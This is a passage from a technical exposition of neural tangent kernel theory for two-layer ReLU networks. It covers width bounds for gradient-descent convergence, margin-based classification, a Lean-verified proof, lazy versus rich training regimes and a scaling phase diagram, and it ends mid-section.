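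All these estimates assume that a neuron moves a short distance compared with the typical size of w_r·x_i, which is 1. *Understanding Multi-phase Optimization Dynamics and Rich Nonlinear Behaviors of ReLU Networks* (2023) analyses a case of rich training in which this assumption fails. In lazy training, the proportion of patterns that change for any given training input tends to zero, but in this case it does not. Many patterns change rapidly in an early phase. Among the neurons still alive after that phase, one class of pattern later switches off, another then switches on, and the rest do not change.

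## Why the kernel stays close to its starting value when the network is wide

The estimates in the previous section assume that a neuron moves only a short distance during training. Proving this involves a circular dependency. Neurons stop moving once the errors are gone, and the errors are certain to vanish quickly only if the kernel's smallest eigenvalue stays well above zero. The eigenvalue stays there only if few neurons flip, which happens only if they have not moved far.

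Du and colleagues resolved the circularity in 2018 for the two-layer ReLU network with frozen output weights. The kernel then has only the hidden-weight part, so λ0 in their argument is the smallest eigenvalue of that part's infinite-width limit matrix.

### Which neurons can flip

Suppose no weight vector moves further than a distance R from its starting value. The inputs have length 1, so w_r·x_i changes by at most R. Neuron r can therefore switch between active and inactive on x_i only if |w_r(0)·x_i| is at most R. Since w_r(0)·x_i follows a standard normal distribution, whose density never exceeds 1/√(2π), the probability of this is at most 2R/√(2π), or about 0.8R.

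This condition is useful because it involves only the initial weights. The trained weights depend on one another and on all the data, so no simple probability statement applies to them. But as long as training moves each weight vector by at most R, the only neurons that can flip on x_i are those that started within R of its boundary, and their number depends only on the random initialisation.

Each neuron that flips on x_i or x_j changes K_ij by at most 1/m. The expected change of an entry is therefore at most 4R/√(2π). Du and colleagues add this up over all n² entries and apply Markov's inequality, by which a non-negative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. The operator norm of a matrix is no larger than the sum of its absolute entries. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

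‖K − K(0)‖ ≤ 4n²R/(√(2π) δ)

for every choice of weights within R of the start. The right-hand side equals λ0/4 when R = √(2π) δλ0/(16n²), or about 0.16 δλ0/n². In a network wide enough for the initial kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be at least 3λ0/4, the eigenvalue then stays above λ0/2 as long as every neuron is within this radius.

### How far a neuron travels

Now suppose that the smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0/2 up to some time t. By the residual equation,

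d‖e‖²/dt = −2 eᵀK e ≤ −λ0 ‖e‖²

so ‖e(t)‖² is at most exp(−λ0 t) ‖e(0)‖². The norm itself decays at half that rate, as exp(−λ0 t/2).

Neuron r moves at velocity −(1/√m) a_r Σ_i e_i 1_i x_i. The length of this vector is at most Σ_i |e_i|/√m, which is at most √(n/m) ‖e‖. Integrating over time gives

‖w_r(t) − w_r(0)‖ ≤ √(n/m) ‖e(0)‖ ∫ exp(−λ0 s/2) ds ≤ 2√n ‖e(0)‖/(√m λ0)

The main text of Du and colleagues' paper omits the factor 2 from this bound because the lemma there uses the squared norm's decay rate as the norm's decay rate. Their appendix has the correct rate. The error changes only a constant in the final width requirement.

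Call the bound R′. It does not grow with time, and it shrinks as 1/√m.

### Closing the circle

Suppose that R′ is smaller than R, but some neuron reaches distance R from its starting value. Let t₀ be the first time this happens. Up to t₀ all neurons are within R of their start, so the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is at least λ0/2. The bound on movement therefore holds up to t₀, and no neuron has moved further than R′, which contradicts one being at distance R. So no neuron ever moves that far, the residual decays exponentially for all time, and the kernel stays within λ0/4 of its starting value.

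What remains is the condition R′ < R, which becomes a condition on the width:

√m > 32 n^(5/2) ‖e(0)‖/(√(2π) δλ0²)

Squaring this condition gives m > 163 n⁵‖e(0)‖²/(λ0⁴δ²). If the targets are bounded, the expected value of ‖e(0)‖² is of order n, so by a second use of Markov's inequality, ‖e(0)‖² is at most of order n/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. A width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) is then sufficient, as in Du and colleagues' theorem.

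Each neuron's movement shrinks only as 1/√m, so the argument first gives a lower bound on √m, which grows as n³/λ0². Adding up the changes of all kernel entries contributes n². Allowing for all examples to push a neuron in the same direction contributes √n, and the size of the initial residual contributes another √n. One factor of 1/λ0 comes from the limit on how much the kernel may change, and the other comes from the time the slowest direction takes to fit. Squaring the bound to get the required width m doubles these powers, which gives n⁶/λ0⁴.

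For a single example, the bound is sharp up to a constant factor. With λ0 = 1/2 and R′ = 4|e(0)|/√m, the expected change in the kernel is at most 3.2|e(0)|/√m, which is eight times the 0.4|e(0)|/√m given by the flip count in the previous section. The bound doubles once because it lets the residual decay at half its true speed, again because it counts neurons on the inactive side of the boundary, which cannot move, and a third time because it counts neurons that move away from the boundary.

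With more examples, the condition overestimates the required width by much more. For two inputs at 60 degrees, the hidden-weight part of the kernel has eigenvalues 2/3 and 1/3 in the infinite-width limit. With ‖e(0)‖² = 3 and δ = 0.1, the condition requires about 130 million neurons, but a rough count of activation flips suggests that a few hundred would be enough.

Du and colleagues extended the theorem to training both layers. The output-weight part of the kernel has no negative eigenvalues, so adding it cannot slow the decay, and the proof can still rely on the hidden-weight part. The hidden-weight part now also changes as a_r² changes, so the proof splits the permitted kernel change between flips and changes in the output weights. Each output weight changes at a rate proportional to its neuron's activations, and the largest of the mn initial activations grows like √log(mn/δ). The required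 width therefore increases by a factor of log(m/δ).

### Finite steps

With steps of size η, a neuron can cross its boundary in the middle of a step, so the outputs no longer change by exactly −ηKe. Du and colleagues handle this by splitting the neurons into two groups for each input x_i. Neurons that started outside the strip around the boundary of x_i cannot flip there, so their effect on f(x_i) is linear in the step. Neurons that started inside the strip may flip, but the slope of the ReLU is never more than 1, so each neuron's activation changes by at most the distance its weights move.

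Expanding the squared residual after one step and bounding each piece shows that it shrinks at least by the factor

1 − ηλ0 + 2Cηn²R/δ + 2Cηn^(3/2)R/δ + η²n²

where C is a constant. The two terms with R come from the neurons inside the strips, and they are small compared with ηλ0 if R is a small multiple of δλ0/n². The last term is the squared length of the step in the space of outputs. It is small compared with ηλ0 if η is a small multiple of λ0/n². The factor is then at most 1 − ηλ0/2. By induction, the residual decays geometrically, and no neuron moves further than 4√n‖e(0)‖/(√m λ0), twice the distance for gradient flow. The width required is of the same order as before.

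At this learning rate, reducing the loss to ε times its starting value takes about (n²/λ0²) log(1/ε) steps. The restriction on η is probably much stricter than necessary. With a fixed kernel, gradient descent converges for any η below 2/λ_max, where λ_max is the kernel matrix's largest eigenvalue. Since λ_max is at most the trace, which is at most n, a learning rate of order 1/n would be small enough. The proof requires an extra factor of λ0/n because it bounds the squared step by its largest possible value and the progress by its smallest. These two extremes cannot occur together, since ‖Ke‖² is at most λ_max eᵀKe.

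### Smaller widths for the same task

Du and colleagues remarked that they had used only the simplest probability inequalities and that better ones would reduce the required width. The number of neurons in a strip is a sum of independent zeros and ones, so it is rarely far from its mean, and Markov's inequality bounds it only crudely. If every entry of the kernel changes by at most order R, the Frobenius norm of the change is at most order nR. This replaces n² with n in the condition on √m and reduces the required width to order n⁴/λ0⁴, the bound that Zhao Song and Xin Yang obtained in 2019. They claim a quadratic width in their title, but Munteanu, Omlor and colleagues (2022) point out in *Bounding the Width of Neural Networks via Coupled Initialization* that this holds only for nearly perpendicular inputs and under a further condition on the kernel.

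Munteanu and colleagues proved that a width of n²/λ0², up to logarithms, is enough for arbitrary inputs. Their hidden neurons start in the cancelling pairs described in the previous section, so the initial output is exactly zero. They also drop the factor 1/√m from the network. A given movement of the weights then changes the output √m times as much, and a neuron needs to move by at most 4√n‖y‖/(mλ0). Keeping this within the permitted radius, which is of order λ0/n, gives a lower bound on m instead of √m, so the bound doesn't need to be squared. Without the pairing, dropping the factor would have made the initial output √m times as large and cancelled the gain.

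The improvement therefore comes partly from changing the network, since a larger output scale makes training lazier. If one keeps the factor 1/√m and only pairs the neurons, a direct calculation with the same steps gives n⁴/λ0⁴ again. Further reduction by this route would also meet another obstacle, because Du and colleagues' argument already requires a width of order n²/λ0² to bring the initial kernel close to its limit.

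Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021), in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*, trained both layers of a network whose activation has bounded first and second derivatives. The gradients of its outputs therefore change smoothly with the weights, without activation flips. Within some radius of the starting weights, the smallest singular value of the matrix of gradients stays at least half its initial value, so this bound holds throughout training if the path of the weights is shorter than that radius. The required width is of order n^1.5/d, up to logarithms, when n grows as a fixed power of the input dimension d, with exponent at least 2. The n^1.5 in their introduction is the number of weights, not neurons.

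Their assumptions also differ in a way that affects the comparison. Unlike Du and colleagues, who allow every target to be of order 1, they require the vector of all n targets to have length at most 1, so typical targets shrink as 1/√n. They also assume that the output weights stay bounded throughout training. Their theorem doesn't cover the ReLU, though they suggest replacing it with a smooth approximation.

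The table lists sufficient widths up to constants. For classification, γ is a margin, explained in the next part, and ε is the target loss.

| Result | Loss and activation | Trained weights | Main assumptions | Sufficient width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | squared, ReLU | hidden | no two inputs parallel | n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³) |
| Zhao Song and Yang | squared, ReLU | hidden | λ0 > 0 | n⁴/λ0⁴ |
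| Munteanu and colleagues | squared, ReLU | hidden | λ0 > 0, paired neurons, no factor 1/√m | n²/λ0² |
| Song and colleagues | squared, smooth | both layers | target vector of length at most 1 | n^1.5/d |
| Ji and Telgarsky | logistic, ReLU | hidden | margin γ | (log(n/δ) + log²(1/ε))/γ⁸ |
| Munteanu and colleagues | logistic, ReLU | hidden | margin γ, paired neurons, no factor 1/√m | log(n)/γ² |

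### Why classification needs only a margin

In the table, Ji and Telgarsky (2019) use a width that grows only with the logarithm of the number of examples, in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*. They trained the hidden weights of the same ReLU network on labels of ±1 with the logistic loss, the average of log(1 + exp(−y_i f(x_i))).

The argument of Du and colleagues does not apply at such a width, because it needs the kernel's smallest eigenvalue to be positive at initialization. The hidden-weight part of the kernel is a matrix of inner products between n vectors with md entries each, so its rank is at most md. If md is smaller than n, its smallest eigenvalue is zero from the start, and some combinations of outputs do not respond to training. With squared loss, an error along such a combination would remain. With logistic loss, the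 zero eigenvalue need not matter, because the outputs do not have to reach particular values. The loss becomes small once every y_i f(x_i) is large, and moving the weights in a single direction can achieve that.

Ji and Telgarsky assume that such a direction exists in the infinite-width limit. More precisely, there is a rule that assigns to every weight vector w a vector v(w) of length at most 1, such that for every example

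y_i E[ v(w)·x_i 1{w·x_i > 0} ] ≥ γ

where the average is over the initial distribution of w. The number γ > 0 is the margin. In a finite network, the corresponding direction U moves neuron r along a_r v(w_r(0))/√m. By Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on the averages of independent bounded variables, U has nearly the margin γ on all n examples if m is well above log(n)/γ². The number of examples enters only through the logarithm, because the chance of failure on any one of them is exponentially small in m.

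Ji and Telgarsky then track the distance between the current weights and a reference point W(0) + BU, where B is of order 1/γ up to logarithms. They use the convexity of the logistic loss and the fact that scaling a ReLU network's hidden weights by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. They show that each step reduces the squared distance by at least η times the current loss minus 2η times the reference point's loss, computed with the current gradients. The squared distance starts at B² or less and cannot become negative, so if the reference point's loss stays small, the average loss along the path must become small too.

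The reference point keeps its small loss if U keeps its margin. Flips change the margin on x_i by at most the fraction of neurons that flipped on x_i. If that fraction stays below γ/2, the margin stays above γ/2, regardless of the number of examples or changes in the rest of the kernel. For squared loss, the proofs above instead require n times the flipped fraction to stay below order λ0.

The eighth power of 1/γ comes from a different term, the change that flips cause in the initial weights' contribution to the output. A neuron can flip on x_i only if |w_r(0)·x_i| is at most R. This holds for about 0.8Rm neurons, so the change is of order √m R². Each neuron moves by at most 4B/(γ√m), and setting R to this value gives a change of order B²/(γ²√m). This must stay below Bγ, the margin that the reference point gains, so m must be of order B²/γ⁶, or 1/γ⁸. In the paired network of Munteanu and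 colleagues, this term vanishes. The only remaining condition on the width is that U inherits its margin from the infinite network, which gives log(n)/γ².

It is fair to call the width polylogarithmic only if the margin does not shrink as the data grow. Ji and Telgarsky give an example in which the label depends on two of d coordinates and the margin is at least 1/(60d), even though there can be 2^d examples. But if the labels are random, the margin is at most 1/√(20n) with probability 0.9, so the factor 1/γ⁸ is at least (20n)⁴ and the width is again polynomial in n. The constants are also large. With n = 1,000, δ = ε = 0.01 and γ = 1/2, the largest value the definition allows, their formula gives about two billion neurons. At γ = 0.1 it gives 8 × 10¹⁴.

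Their guarantee is also of a weaker kind, as Song and colleagues note. It covers the average loss over the steps so far, which falls below ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε. Du and colleagues guarantee that the squared loss falls exponentially and that the kernel stays close to its starting value however long training runs.

### How narrow the network can be

Munteanu and colleagues also asked how much of the required width is unavoidable. They place n points at equal distances on a circle and give them alternating labels. The network's output is linear in x except where a neuron switches on or off, so sliding the points inwards onto the edges of a square doesn't change the sign of any output. Along the edges, the output is a piecewise linear function of position, and its slope can change only at the four corners and where the path crosses a neuron's boundary. Each boundary meets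 the path twice. The slope must change between any three neighbouring points on the same edge, because their labels alternate. A network that classifies all the points correctly must therefore have a width at least of order n, however it was trained.

The margin in this example is of order 1/n, so the bound can also be written as 1/γ. Arguments that start from the linearised network need a somewhat larger width. The linearised network can separate the labels at initialisation only if each group of four neighbouring points has some neuron's boundary inside it. Hitting every group with random boundaries takes about n log n of them, just as collecting all n coupons in a set takes about n log n random draws. Gradient descent might still succeed in a narrower network, but the kernel argument could not explain why.

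This leaves a gap between 1/γ and 1/γ². In two dimensions, Munteanu and colleagues closed the gap up to a logarithmic factor by constructing a better direction than U. They conjecture that 1/γ² is right in general, and suggest 1/γ² random points with random labels in about log(1/γ) dimensions as a possible hard case.

These are worst cases. For random inputs on a sphere, Munteanu and colleagues cite a 2020 result by Daniely that about n/d paired neurons can memorise all but a small fraction of random labels. Such a network has about as many weights as there are examples.

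### A machine-checked proof

*Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (Zhu, 2026) gives a complete proof of a version of the convergence theorem in Lean, a language in which a program accepts a theorem only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results.

The network has one hidden layer, the factor 1/√m, squared loss and paired neurons, and gradient flow trains both layers. Each neuron also has a frozen bias, a constant added to w_r·x. The activation and its derivative must be bounded, and the derivative must change at a bounded rate. Zhu verified these properties in Lean for tanh. The theorem assumes that the smallest eigenvalue λ0 of the limiting kernel, which now includes the output-weight part, is positive. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gradient flow exists, is unique and satisfies ‖e(t)‖² ≤ ‖y‖² exp(−λ0 t/2). This rate is half that of Du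 and colleagues because the proof allows the smallest eigenvalue of the initial kernel to be as low as λ0/2 by chance.

The ReLU fails the conditions because it is unbounded and its slope jumps at zero. Capping it at a maximum value would fix only the first problem. With a smooth activation, the kernel changes by at most a constant times the distance the neurons move, and this bound is deterministic. With the ReLU, the jump means that one has to count the neurons near each boundary. Zhu's proof that the flow exists and is unique also does not apply, because it requires a gradient that varies continuously with the weights. The gradient of the ReLU network is discontinuous, and neurons can get stuck at a boundary, as in the two-input example of the previous section. Zhu leaves the extension to non-smooth activations for future work.

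To formalise the argument, Zhu had to write out steps that informal proofs tend to skip, including the existence of the flow and the first-exit argument. Zhu assumed the bound on the neurons' movement in an earlier version but derived it in the final one.

For 16 inputs in 8 dimensions, with λ0 between 0.048 and 0.066 and δ = 0.01, the theorem requires between 2.5 × 10¹⁵ and 5.4 × 10¹⁵ neurons. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions, it requires between 1.0 × 10¹⁶ and 5.5 × 10¹⁶. Almost all of this width comes from the condition that the kernel stay close to its starting value during training. In the smaller case, getting the initial kernel close to its infinite-width limit takes only about 2 × 10⁸ neurons.

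One can see why by putting the constants for tanh into Zhu's definitions. For inputs of length 1 and targets of ±1, the condition on movement becomes

√m > 672 n²/λ0²

The factor n⁴/λ0⁴ is about 10¹⁰ for 16 examples and λ0 = 0.05, and the squared constant multiplies this by 450,000. The power of m is probably too pessimistic as well. Zhu's bound on the kernel's change falls only as 1/√m, whereas for smooth activations the random signs of the output weights make the change of order 1/m. For the ReLU, when only the hidden weights are trained, activation flips do produce a change of order 1/√m.

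Zhu also improved the step that compares the initial kernel with its limit. This step uses the matrix Bernstein inequality, whose variance term is usually bounded by the square of the largest possible contribution of a neuron pair. Zhu instead bounded the actual variance. The idea is classical, but making the variance an explicit input of the Lean theorem showed how loose the usual bound is. For 32 inputs in 16 dimensions and a permitted deviation of 0.3, the estimated width falls from 1.7 million to between 14,000 and 18,000. Lean verifies the inequality, but the widths rest on numerical estimates of the variance. The main theorem does not use the sharper version yet and would gain little from it, because the condition on movement mostly determines the required width.

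### Which norm to use for the linearisation error

Zhu also observes that, by Taylor's theorem, the difference between the network and its linearisation is at most half the largest second derivative times the squared distance the weights have moved. Both factors depend on how one measures distance in weight space, which informal proofs often do not specify.

In the Euclidean norm on the weights, the second derivative is of order 1/√m and the total movement is bounded independently of the width, so the error is of order 1/√m, as expected. This version has been checked in Lean, with the decay of the residual as a hypothesis. The bound is much worse if a change of the weights is measured by the largest change in any neuron. A change of size 1 can then move all m neurons at once, each in the direction that affects the output most, and Zhu calculated that the second derivative is of order √m.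 If the movement is only known to be of order 1, the bound on the error is also of order √m, which is useless.

The problem with the neuron-by-neuron norm can be avoided by using Zhu's own theorem, which shows that each neuron moves by at most order 1/√m. Inserting this bound instead of a movement of order 1 gives an error of order √m × (1/√m)² = 1/√m. This direct calculation is not in Zhu's paper. The problem comes from combining a worst-case second derivative with a movement bound that ignores how the movement is spread over the neurons.

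### The bounds and the measurements

For the 1,000 random inputs in Du and colleagues' experiment, λ0 is about 1/4. With δ = 0.1, the width condition derived above requires about 6 × 10²⁴ neurons, too many for any computer to test the theorem at that width. The corresponding radius R is 4 × 10⁻⁹, while a weight vector has an initial length of about 32. Among the networks that Du and colleagues could train, the loss fell faster in the wider ones. They suspect this happened because the wider networks' kernels were more stable, which kept their smallest eigenvalues larger.

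Lee and colleagues found that the kernel's change shrinks as 1/m in deeper ReLU networks, which is faster than the 1/√m rate in the bounds. This is consistent with the bounds, which only limit the change from above.

In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) found exponents in between. They trained dense networks with three and four layers on small samples of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (images of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and averaged over 20 runs. They measured the relative increase in the kernel's trace, the sum of its eigenvalues, from the start of training to the point of lowest test loss. In wide networks this increase fell as m^(−0.8) with three layers and as m^(−0.7) with four, on all three datasets. The decline began at a width of about 500 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

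These exponents are weak evidence for a mixture of 1/m from the smooth terms and 1/√m from the flips, because Nikolaou and colleagues used cross-entropy loss and the Adam optimiser. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the outputs up after the examples are correctly classified. Adam rescales each weight's gradient by the gradient's recent size, so a weight's movement does not automatically shrink as 1/√m when its gradient does. In their networks, the trace at initialisation grew with width, but the growth of the trace for a given improvement in the training loss did not depend on width. If the initial trace were exactly proportional to width, the relative increase would fall as 1/m, and the measured decline is somewhat slower than that.

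The trace would also be a good way to separate the two effects in the two-layer ReLU network. On the estimates of the previous section, the smooth terms raise the diagonal of the kernel and the flips lower it. For nearly perpendicular inputs with targets of ±1, the trace should therefore rise slightly during training in networks narrower than roughly 9n² neurons and fall slightly in wider ones. For n = 10 examples, this width is about 900 neurons, which is small enough to test experimentally. None of the sweeps described here covers both sides of that width for this network. The random spread between initialisations need not hide the effect if one compares each network's kernel with its own starting value.

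Kalvankar's 2026 master's thesis, *Training Dynamics of Overparameterized Neural Networks*, studied a ReLU network with one hidden layer on inputs from a circle. The eigenfunctions of limiting kernels on the circle are waves of different frequencies, and lower frequencies have larger eigenvalues. When the kernel was frozen at its initial value, the low-frequency deviation from this picture shrank as 1/√m. That rate describes the randomness of the initial kernel, not its movement during training. When the kernel could evolve, narrow networks departed systematically from the prediction. They reached a lower loss because the kernel's lowest-frequency components grew stronger, even though its eigenvectors did not come closer to the waves.

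## How the scale of the weights and of the output decides whether the kernel moves

So far the output has been scaled by 1/√m and the weights have started at a size of about 1. With these choices, training gets lazier as the network gets wider. But Munteanu and colleagues reduced the width they needed partly by dropping the factor 1/√m, so laziness must depend on more than width.

To separate the effects, write the network as

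f(x) = s Σ_r a_r σ(w_r·x)

where s is an output scale that may depend on m. At the start each a_r is ±τ_a, and the entries of w_r are normal with standard deviation τ_w. The standard network has s = 1/√m and τ_a = τ_w = 1.

### One law for every scaling

Take a single training example of length 1 and suppose that no neuron flips. The kernel λ = K(x, x) is s² times the sum of a_r² + σ(w_r·x)² over the active neurons. Repeating the earlier derivation with s in place of 1/√m gives

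df/dt = −λ e

dλ/dt = −4s² e f

so λ² − 4s²f² stays constant. Half of the neurons are active at the start, so λ begins near s²m(τ_a² + τ_w²)/2. If the output starts at zero and training takes it to the target y, the kernel ends at

λ(0) √(1 + y²/Y²), where Y = s m (τ_a² + τ_w²)/4

The kernel therefore barely moves if |y| is far below Y. If |y| is far above Y, the kernel ends near 2s|y|, whatever the initial weights were. Width matters only through Y, which also depends on the scales of the output and the weights. The table gives the factor by which λ grows for a target of 1.

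| Scaling | Y | Width 100 | Width 10,000 | Width 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1/√m, weights of size 1 | √m/2 | 1.02 | 1.0002 | 1.000002 |
| s = 1, weights of size m^(−0.4) | m^0.2/2 | 1.28 | 1.05 | 1.008 |
| s = 1/m, weights of size 1 | 1/2 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| s = 1, weights of size m^(−0.6) | 1/(2m^0.2) | 5.1 | 12.7 | 31.7 |

The third row is the mean-field scaling. Its kernel changes by the same factor at every width, so taking the width to infinity does not make training lazy. Neurons that switch off lower the factor only slightly, as in the earlier example with width 100 and target 10, which is the same network up to a rescaling. The kernel is of order 1/m, so one multiplies the learning rate by m to train in a reasonable time. Each neuron then moves a distance of order 1, whatever the width. Chizat and colleagues describe the infinite-width limit with a partial differential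 equation for how the distribution of the neurons' weights evolves.

Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025), in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks*, set s = 1/(γ₀m), where γ₀ is an adjustable constant. Then Y = 1/(2γ₀), and the kernel grows by a factor of √(1 + 4γ₀²y²). As γ₀ goes to 0, training becomes lazy. At a fixed γ₀, the kernel adapts to the data even in an infinitely wide network. For deeper networks, the corresponding choice is called maximal update parameterisation, or μP.

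In the second and fourth rows there is no output factor, and the weights start at size m^(−γ), where γ is an exponent and not the margin of the previous section. Then Y = m^(1−2γ)/2, which grows with width if γ is below 1/2. Multiplying all weights of a two-layer ReLU network by c multiplies its output by c², so shrinking the weights is equivalent to shrinking the output factor, apart from the speed of training. Setting γ = 1/4 therefore reproduces the standard network, and γ = 1/2 reproduces the mean-field one.

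Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Decay and Neuron Condensation*, proved a version of this for several training examples, with scalar inputs and a bias in each neuron. For γ from 1/4 up to 1/2, the kernel's eigenvalues are of order m^(1−2γ), while fitting the data changes the kernel by at most order (log m)^1.5. A count of flips in the one-example network suggests that this bound is sharp apart from the logarithm, because the neurons that switch off reduce λ by about 0.2|y| at any width. Below γ = 1/4 the initial output grows with width, but pairing the neurons avoids this.

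### The general criterion

Chizat and colleagues derived a condition for laziness that applies to any smooth model. Consider one small gradient step. It reduces the loss L by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L. It also changes the matrix J of output gradients by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖·‖H‖/‖J‖, where H collects the second derivatives of the outputs. Training is lazy if the loss falls by a large fraction before J has changed noticeably. For squared loss, this holds when

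‖e(0)‖ · ‖H‖ / ‖J‖² ≪ 1

In the one-example network, ‖J‖² = λ(0). The only nonzero second derivatives are the mixed derivatives with respect to a neuron's output weight and its activation. Each equals s, so ‖H‖ = s. The left-hand side of the criterion is then s|y|/λ(0) = |y|/(2Y), so the criterion and the conservation law give the same condition for a large target.

The criterion is sufficient but not necessary, and the theorems built on it have conservative constants. For example, one theorem guarantees exponential convergence for models with enough parameters to fit any targets. For the one-example network with fixed activation patterns, this theorem requires |y| < Y/16, although the exact solution converges for every y.

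For two-layer networks with weights of order 1, Chizat and colleagues bound the left-hand side by a constant times 1/√m + 1/(sm). The first term comes from the random initial output and the second from the targets. Training therefore becomes lazy as m grows if s shrinks more slowly than 1/m, but the width needed can be very large. With s = m^(−0.9), Y is still only about 2 at a width of a million.

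They also compared the test performance of lazy and rich training. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on 100-dimensional inputs labelled by a network with three hidden neurons. With s = 1/√m the test loss got worse as the width increased, while with s = 1/m it stayed close to zero. This task suits rich training because a network whose neurons can change direction may find the directions of the three labelling neurons. On CIFAR-10, a wide convolutional network of the VGG-11 type reached 89.7 per cent test accuracy with standard training and 61.7 per cent when a very large output factor kept it linearised. The linearised network classified only 61.0 per cent of its training images correctly, so much of the gap comes from its failure to fit the data.

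### Kernel and rich regimes in a solvable model

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, worked out how the scale of the initial weights determines which solution training finds. Their simplest model is a linear predictor whose coefficient on feature i is β_i = u_i² − v_i², where both weights start at α. Gradient flow keeps the product u_i v_i equal to α². The model's tangent kernel gives feature i the weight 4(u_i² + v_i²), which is therefore

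8α² √(1 + β_i²/(4α⁴))

This is the one-example law applied to each coefficient separately, with 2α² in place of Y. If α is large, all features keep the same weight in the kernel, and training finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. If α is small, coefficients that have already grown change faster, which favours solutions with a few large coefficients. Woodworth and colleagues proved that in the limit α → 0, when training fits the data, it finds the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values of the coefficients.

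A polynomially large α is enough to come close to the kernel limit, but coming close to the rich limit can require an exponentially small α. When the true predictor uses only r of the d features, about r log d examples are enough in the rich limit, while the kernel limit requires a number proportional to d.

They also found that width itself affects which regime a model is in. In a model that factorises a matrix into two factors with inner dimension k and random entries of size α, the initial predictions are of order α²√k, because each is a sum of k terms with random signs. The transition between the regimes occurs at α²k ≈ 1. In the one-example formula with s = 1, Y likewise grows as mτ², a factor of √m faster than the initial output. A wide network can therefore be lazy even if its initial output is tiny.

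Woodworth and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 5,000 hidden neurons on MNIST with cross-entropy loss, multiplying a standard initialisation by α. The test error was about 1.4 per cent for α up to 2 and about 2.4 per cent for α of 50 or more. Training only the output weights gave 2.7 per cent. Every network classified all training images correctly, so here the differences in test error reflect which solution each one found. The standard initialisation, α = 1, lay just outside the kernel regime.

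### What one example leaves out

The conservation law assumes that no neuron flips, and so treats the network as linear. It also gives no information about direction, because with one input only the component of w_r along that input changes. With several inputs, a neuron can turn and become active on a different set of them.

A direct estimate shows when this matters. While the kernel is roughly constant, the activation of each active neuron moves by about sτ_a|y|/λ(0). Compared with its initial size τ_w, that is

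(τ_a/τ_w) · |y|/(2Y)

If the two layers have weights of similar size, this is small whenever |y| is far below Y, and the law's conclusion still holds. The flips then change the kernel by a fraction of order |y|/Y, which is larger than the y²/Y² change from the smooth terms, but both go to zero as |y|/Y does.

If the output weights are much larger than the hidden weights, the law's prediction can be wrong. For example, with s = 1, m = 10,000, τ_a = 0.1, τ_w = 0.0001 and y = 1, we get Y = 25, and the law predicts that the kernel grows by 0.08 per cent. But only about 2,500 neurons are active with a positive output weight, and to produce an output of 1 each of them must reach an activation of 0.004, which is 40 times its initial scale. Gradient descent also pushes the pre-activations of the 2,500 active neurons with negative output weights below zero, so these neurons all switch off and λ falls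 from 50 to 25.

For the kernel to stay put, the hidden weights must also move little relative to their size. If τ_a is the larger of the two, this requires |y| to be far below s m τ_a τ_w, a stricter condition than |y| ≪ Y. If τ_w is the larger, the condition |y| ≪ Y is already enough. Up to constants, the two cases combine into

|y| ≪ s m τ_w · max(τ_a, τ_w)

### The phase diagram

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Phase diagram for two-layer ReLU neural networks at infinite-width limit*, turned the same considerations into a map of all power-law scalings. Its coordinates are two exponents, here called p and q (they write γ and γ′):

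s τ_a τ_w = m^(−p) and τ_a/τ_w = m^(−q)

The exponent p sets the overall scale of the network, and q sets the ratio between the layers. The argument starts from the largest target the network can fit while its hidden weights stay near their initial values. If the output weights keep their initial size, this target is of order s m τ_a τ_w, or m^(1−p). If the hidden weights are larger than the output weights, the output weights can grow to a comparable size, which raises the limit to s m τ_w², or m^(1−p+q). For targets of order 1, training is therefore lazy in the infinite-width limit if p < 1 or q > p − 1. The boundary is the line p = 1 for q ≤ 0 and the line q = p − 1 for q > 0.

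Luo and colleagues proved that on the lazy side, which they call the linear regime, the relative change of the hidden weights goes to 0 as m grows. On the other side, the change goes to infinity, provided training fits the data. They call that side the condensed regime because in their experiments the active neurons gathered around a few directions. On the boundary, the change stays of order 1.

| Initialisation | s | τ_a | τ_w | p | q | Regime |
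|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tangent-kernel | 1/√m | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | linear |
| LeCun | 1 | √(1/m) | √(1/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| He | 1 | √(2/m) | √(2/d) | 1/2 | 1/2 | linear |
| Xavier | 1 | √(2/(m+1)) | √(2/(m+d)) | 1 | 0 | boundary |
| Mean-field | 1/m | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | boundary |

The boundary was tested by training networks of 1,000 to 40,000 neurons on four points on a line. The relative change of the hidden weights shrank with width at some pairs of exponents and grew at others, and the switch happened close to the predicted lines. A similar sweep on MNIST gave the same result. With q = 0, the function fitted to the four points was jagged at p = 1/2, smooth at p = 1, and made of straight segments at larger p.

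The map shows how much the hidden weights move, which can differ from how much the kernel moves. In the strip where p > 1 and q > p − 1, the output weights can grow many times over, and the hidden-weight part of the kernel grows with them. The whole kernel still changes little, because its output-weight part is much larger. The map also holds the input dimension d fixed while m grows. For He initialisation and unit-length inputs, Y = (1 + m/d)/2, so a network is far into the lazy regime only if it has many more neurons than input dimensions. The MNIST network of Woodworth and colleagues, with m = 5,000 and d = 784, has Y ≈ 3.7 by this formula. This roughly fits their finding that it was near the edge of the lazy regime, but the comparison is inexact because they did not use squared loss and real images need not have length 1.

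### Imbalance between the layers

The ratio between the layers has a lasting effect because gradient flow preserves a measure of it. For each neuron, a_r² and ‖w_r‖² both change at the rate −2s a_r Σ_k e_k σ(w_r·x_k), so

a_r² − ‖w_r‖² = constant

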